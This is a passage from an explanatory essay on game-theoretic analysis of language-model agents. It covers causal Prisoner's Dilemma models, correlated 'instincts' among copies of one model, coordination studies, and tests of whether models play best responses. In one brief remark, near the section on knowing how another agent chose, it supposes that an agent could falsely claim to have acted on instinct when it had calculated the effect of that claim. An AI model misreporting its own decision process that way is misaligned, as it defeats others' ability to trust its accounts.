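which is more than one half if q is above 1/6. A driver who always makes the better choice will switch from left to right at exactly this point. An observer who sees the switch can work backwards to the figure of 0.4, so the driver's behaviour must in some way contain that figure. Other changes to the environment reveal other parts of the model. In 2025, Richens and colleagues proved a related result for agents that can achieve many different goals over many steps. Such agents must have learned to predict how their environment responds to their actions.

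The theorems do not show that any particular language model is this capable, or imply that an agent understands its own instincts. In the Causal Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent could learn everything about how the courts respond to its deliberate actions and still not know whether it is in M1 or M2. To find out, it would have to compare its instincts with the payoffs that follow.

### Testing agents by assigning their moves

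A developer could test agents in a simulator by assigning their moves at random and recording the payoffs. This produces a classical payoff table, which does not determine the agents' payoffs when they act on their own dispositions. The developer might hope to fill this gap by also counting how often the agents choose each move.

The Causal Prisoner's Dilemma shows why this can fail. In M1, each prisoner acting on instinct defects 60% of the time, independently of the other. Weighting the four classical payoffs by these frequencies gives

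0.16 × (−0.98) + 0.24 × (−6.96) + 0.24 × (−0.48) + 0.36 × (−1.92) = −2.63.

Yet the prisoners get 0. The calculation fails because they defect exactly when defecting does no harm. In M2, the same method predicts −2.45, which happens to be close to the true payoff of −2.42. A developer who checked the method only in M2 would think it worked.

Li and Shirado's games contain no hidden common cause, so the figures of 195 and 116 points calculated above by the same method are sound. Developers can look for such a cause by also letting the agents choose for themselves and comparing the results with the weighted average. This test works only if the simulator includes whatever the agents respond to in real use. If real emails contain revealing phrases that the simulated ones lack, the test will find no difference.

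### Copies of one model

Many agents may run on the same language model. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured how alike such copies choose. They gave 16 models and 301 people open-ended requests, such as to name a city or a colour. Some only had to give a valid answer. Others had to match another player's answer, or to avoid matching it. The table shows how often two players gave the same answer:

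| Players | Any valid answer | Trying to match | Trying to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 37% | 53% | 9% |

Copies of a model did better than people when they had to choose the same option, but worse when they had to choose different ones. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy made little difference on average.

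In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in games with payoff tables. They told each of 13 models that the other player was running the same model and did not let the two communicate. On their scale, 1 is the best joint outcome, −1 is the worst, and 0 is the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium. When the players had to choose different actions, three of the smaller models, all from Google's Gemma family, scored below −0.5, though they would have scored about 0 by choosing at random with equal probabilities. Two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above 0 in nearly all the games.

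A score above 0 does not always mean that a model did better than Nash equilibrium allows. In one of Sinishaw and colleagues' examples, two copies of a model both choose A and get 3 and 2, compared with 1.2 each in the mixed equilibrium, but both choosing A is also a Nash equilibrium.

GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in games that reward different choices. If every way of differing gives the same payoff, two copies with the same instructions cannot average more than 0, because they differ most often when both choose each option with equal probability. The copies must therefore have had different information. Sinishaw and colleagues write that they queried the copies as players 1 and 2, but also that no player number was available to break the tie. If the copies could see their numbers, that would explain the score.

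### When copies' instincts are correlated

Maiti and Bareinboim assume that players' instincts are independent of one another in any given state. Players can still agree often under this assumption. If a model is known to name Paris 90% of the time, two copies will usually agree, but one copy's answer does not help to predict the other's. Ballestero and colleagues drew each answer separately in this way. Independence fails if the players don't know which answer the model favours, because each player's own answer is then a clue to the other's.

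For example, suppose two copies of a model must each save a file on server A or server B, without communicating. Each earns 1 if they choose the same server and 0 otherwise. The wording of their shared instructions makes the model favour one server, which is equally likely to be A or B. Given the wording, each copy's first answer is independently the favoured server 90% of the time. The rules that turn these first answers into moves do not take the wording into account.

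If the wording favours A, both copies are inclined to choose A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it favours B, that probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The average is 0.41, and the other cases follow in the same way:

| | Copy 2 is inclined to A | Copy 2 is inclined to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Copy 1 is inclined to A** | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| **Copy 1 is inclined to B** | 0.09 | 0.41 |

If the instincts were independent, every cell would be 0.25.

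If both copies follow their instincts, they match 82% of the time and each earns 0.82 on average. This is an equilibrium because when one copy is inclined to choose A, the other shares the inclination with probability 0.41/0.5 = 0.82, so choosing A yields 0.82 and choosing B yields 0.18. Two copies that flipped coins would earn 0.5 each. Two copies that always chose A would earn 1 each, but they would need some way to settle on A rather than B.

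Now suppose they earn 1 only if they choose different servers. If both follow their instincts, each earns 0.18. If both oppose their instincts, they match just as often and earn the same. If only one opposed its instinct, each would earn 0.82, but identical copies with identical instructions cannot decide which one should. Their best common rule is to ignore their instincts and flip coins, which yields 0.5. On the scale of Sinishaw and colleagues, following instinct would score 0.64 in the matching game and −0.64 in this one.

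An analyst who assumed that instincts were independent would expect 0.5 from following them in either game. A Bayesian game with correlated types gives the right answer. As Maiti and Bareinboim define it, the learning algorithm CNash-VI-FO estimates how often each player has each instinct. It would need a small change to estimate how often each combination of instincts occurs instead. The algorithm receives every player's instincts after each round, so it has the necessary data.

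Repeated play causes a second problem if the wording stays the same, because Maiti and Bareinboim also assume that new hidden causes arise in every round. If both copies follow their instincts and choose A in the first round, the probability that the wording favours A is 0.81/0.82, or about 99%. The first round therefore helps to predict the second, but a method that uses only the current state and instincts would not use that information.

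### Knowing how another agent chose

When two agents move at the same time, knowing whether the other answers at once or reasons first can help an agent choose its move. Li and Shirado's results imply that GPT-4o, which answers at once, gives its points away 95% of the time, while o1, which reasons first, does so 16% of the time. In their game, this information would not change an agent's best reply, because keeping the points is always worth 100 more than giving them away.

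In the earlier stag hunt, where a shared stag is worth 2 to each hunter and a hare 1, the best choice could depend on whether the partner acts quickly or reasons first. Going for the stag yields 1.9 on average with a quick partner who does the same 95% of the time, but only 0.32 with a reasoning partner who does so 16% of the time, which makes the hare better. The percentages come from a different game, so this example only illustrates the principle.

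Once the second agent can see the first agent's move, it doesn't need to predict it. How the first agent chose then matters only if the move reveals something else that affects the payoffs, as in the example of the two drivers. If another agent knew that a model cooperated because its instructions contain the word "cooperate", it would have no reason to treat the move as a clue to the model's circumstances.

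The second agent must also be able to find out how the first one chose. An agent could claim to have acted on its first answer when it had in fact calculated what the claim would achieve. A record kept by the program that carries out the moves would be better evidence than the agent's own account.

### Replacing equilibrium or adding information

Thumm argues that theories of language-model agents should not assume that the agents play best responses, because the models' learned tendencies and ways of reasoning do not neatly match rational choice. He calls for theories that model how agents learn, include limits on rationality that persist in equilibrium, and use non-equilibrium concepts such as evolutionary stability and satisficing. He also wants these theories to treat agents as uncertain about their opponents' capabilities.

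Some evidence supports his doubts about best responses. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games, including ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when defecting earns more points and the other player can no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round nine and never in round ten. The wording effect that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found is even harder to reconcile with best responses, because the payoffs did not change.

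But cooperation in the last round can also be a best response if a model cares about the other player's points. In Affonso's game, mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other gets 0. Suppose a player values a point for the other player w times as much as a point for itself. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3w and defecting is worth 5. If the other defects, cooperating is worth 5w and defecting is worth 1 + w. Cooperation is the best reply in both cases if w is more than 2/3. However, this explanation needs to be tested in other games, because an analyst can fit a lot of behaviour by choosing w afterwards.

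Equilibrium theory already includes part of what Thumm asks for. Quantal response describes errors that persist in equilibrium. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a small group using a different strategy cannot displace it. Any such strategy is a best response to itself, so evolutionary stability is a refinement of Nash equilibrium rather than an alternative to it.

Maiti and Bareinboim keep equilibrium but include in each player's information that player's instinct. Their approach can apply to a language model even if the model is not rational. The model supplies the instinct, however odd, and a developer decides whether to follow, override or reverse it. Only the developers need to choose best responses.

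Developers would still need to know how their models' instincts behave, and this can change quickly. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, but rose from 8.3% in Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% in Gemini 3 Flash. A rule that suits one version of a model may do harm with the next. If an update turned both prisoners' instincts from always wrong to always right, and their developers kept reversing them, each prisoner's payoff would fall from 0 to −2.42.
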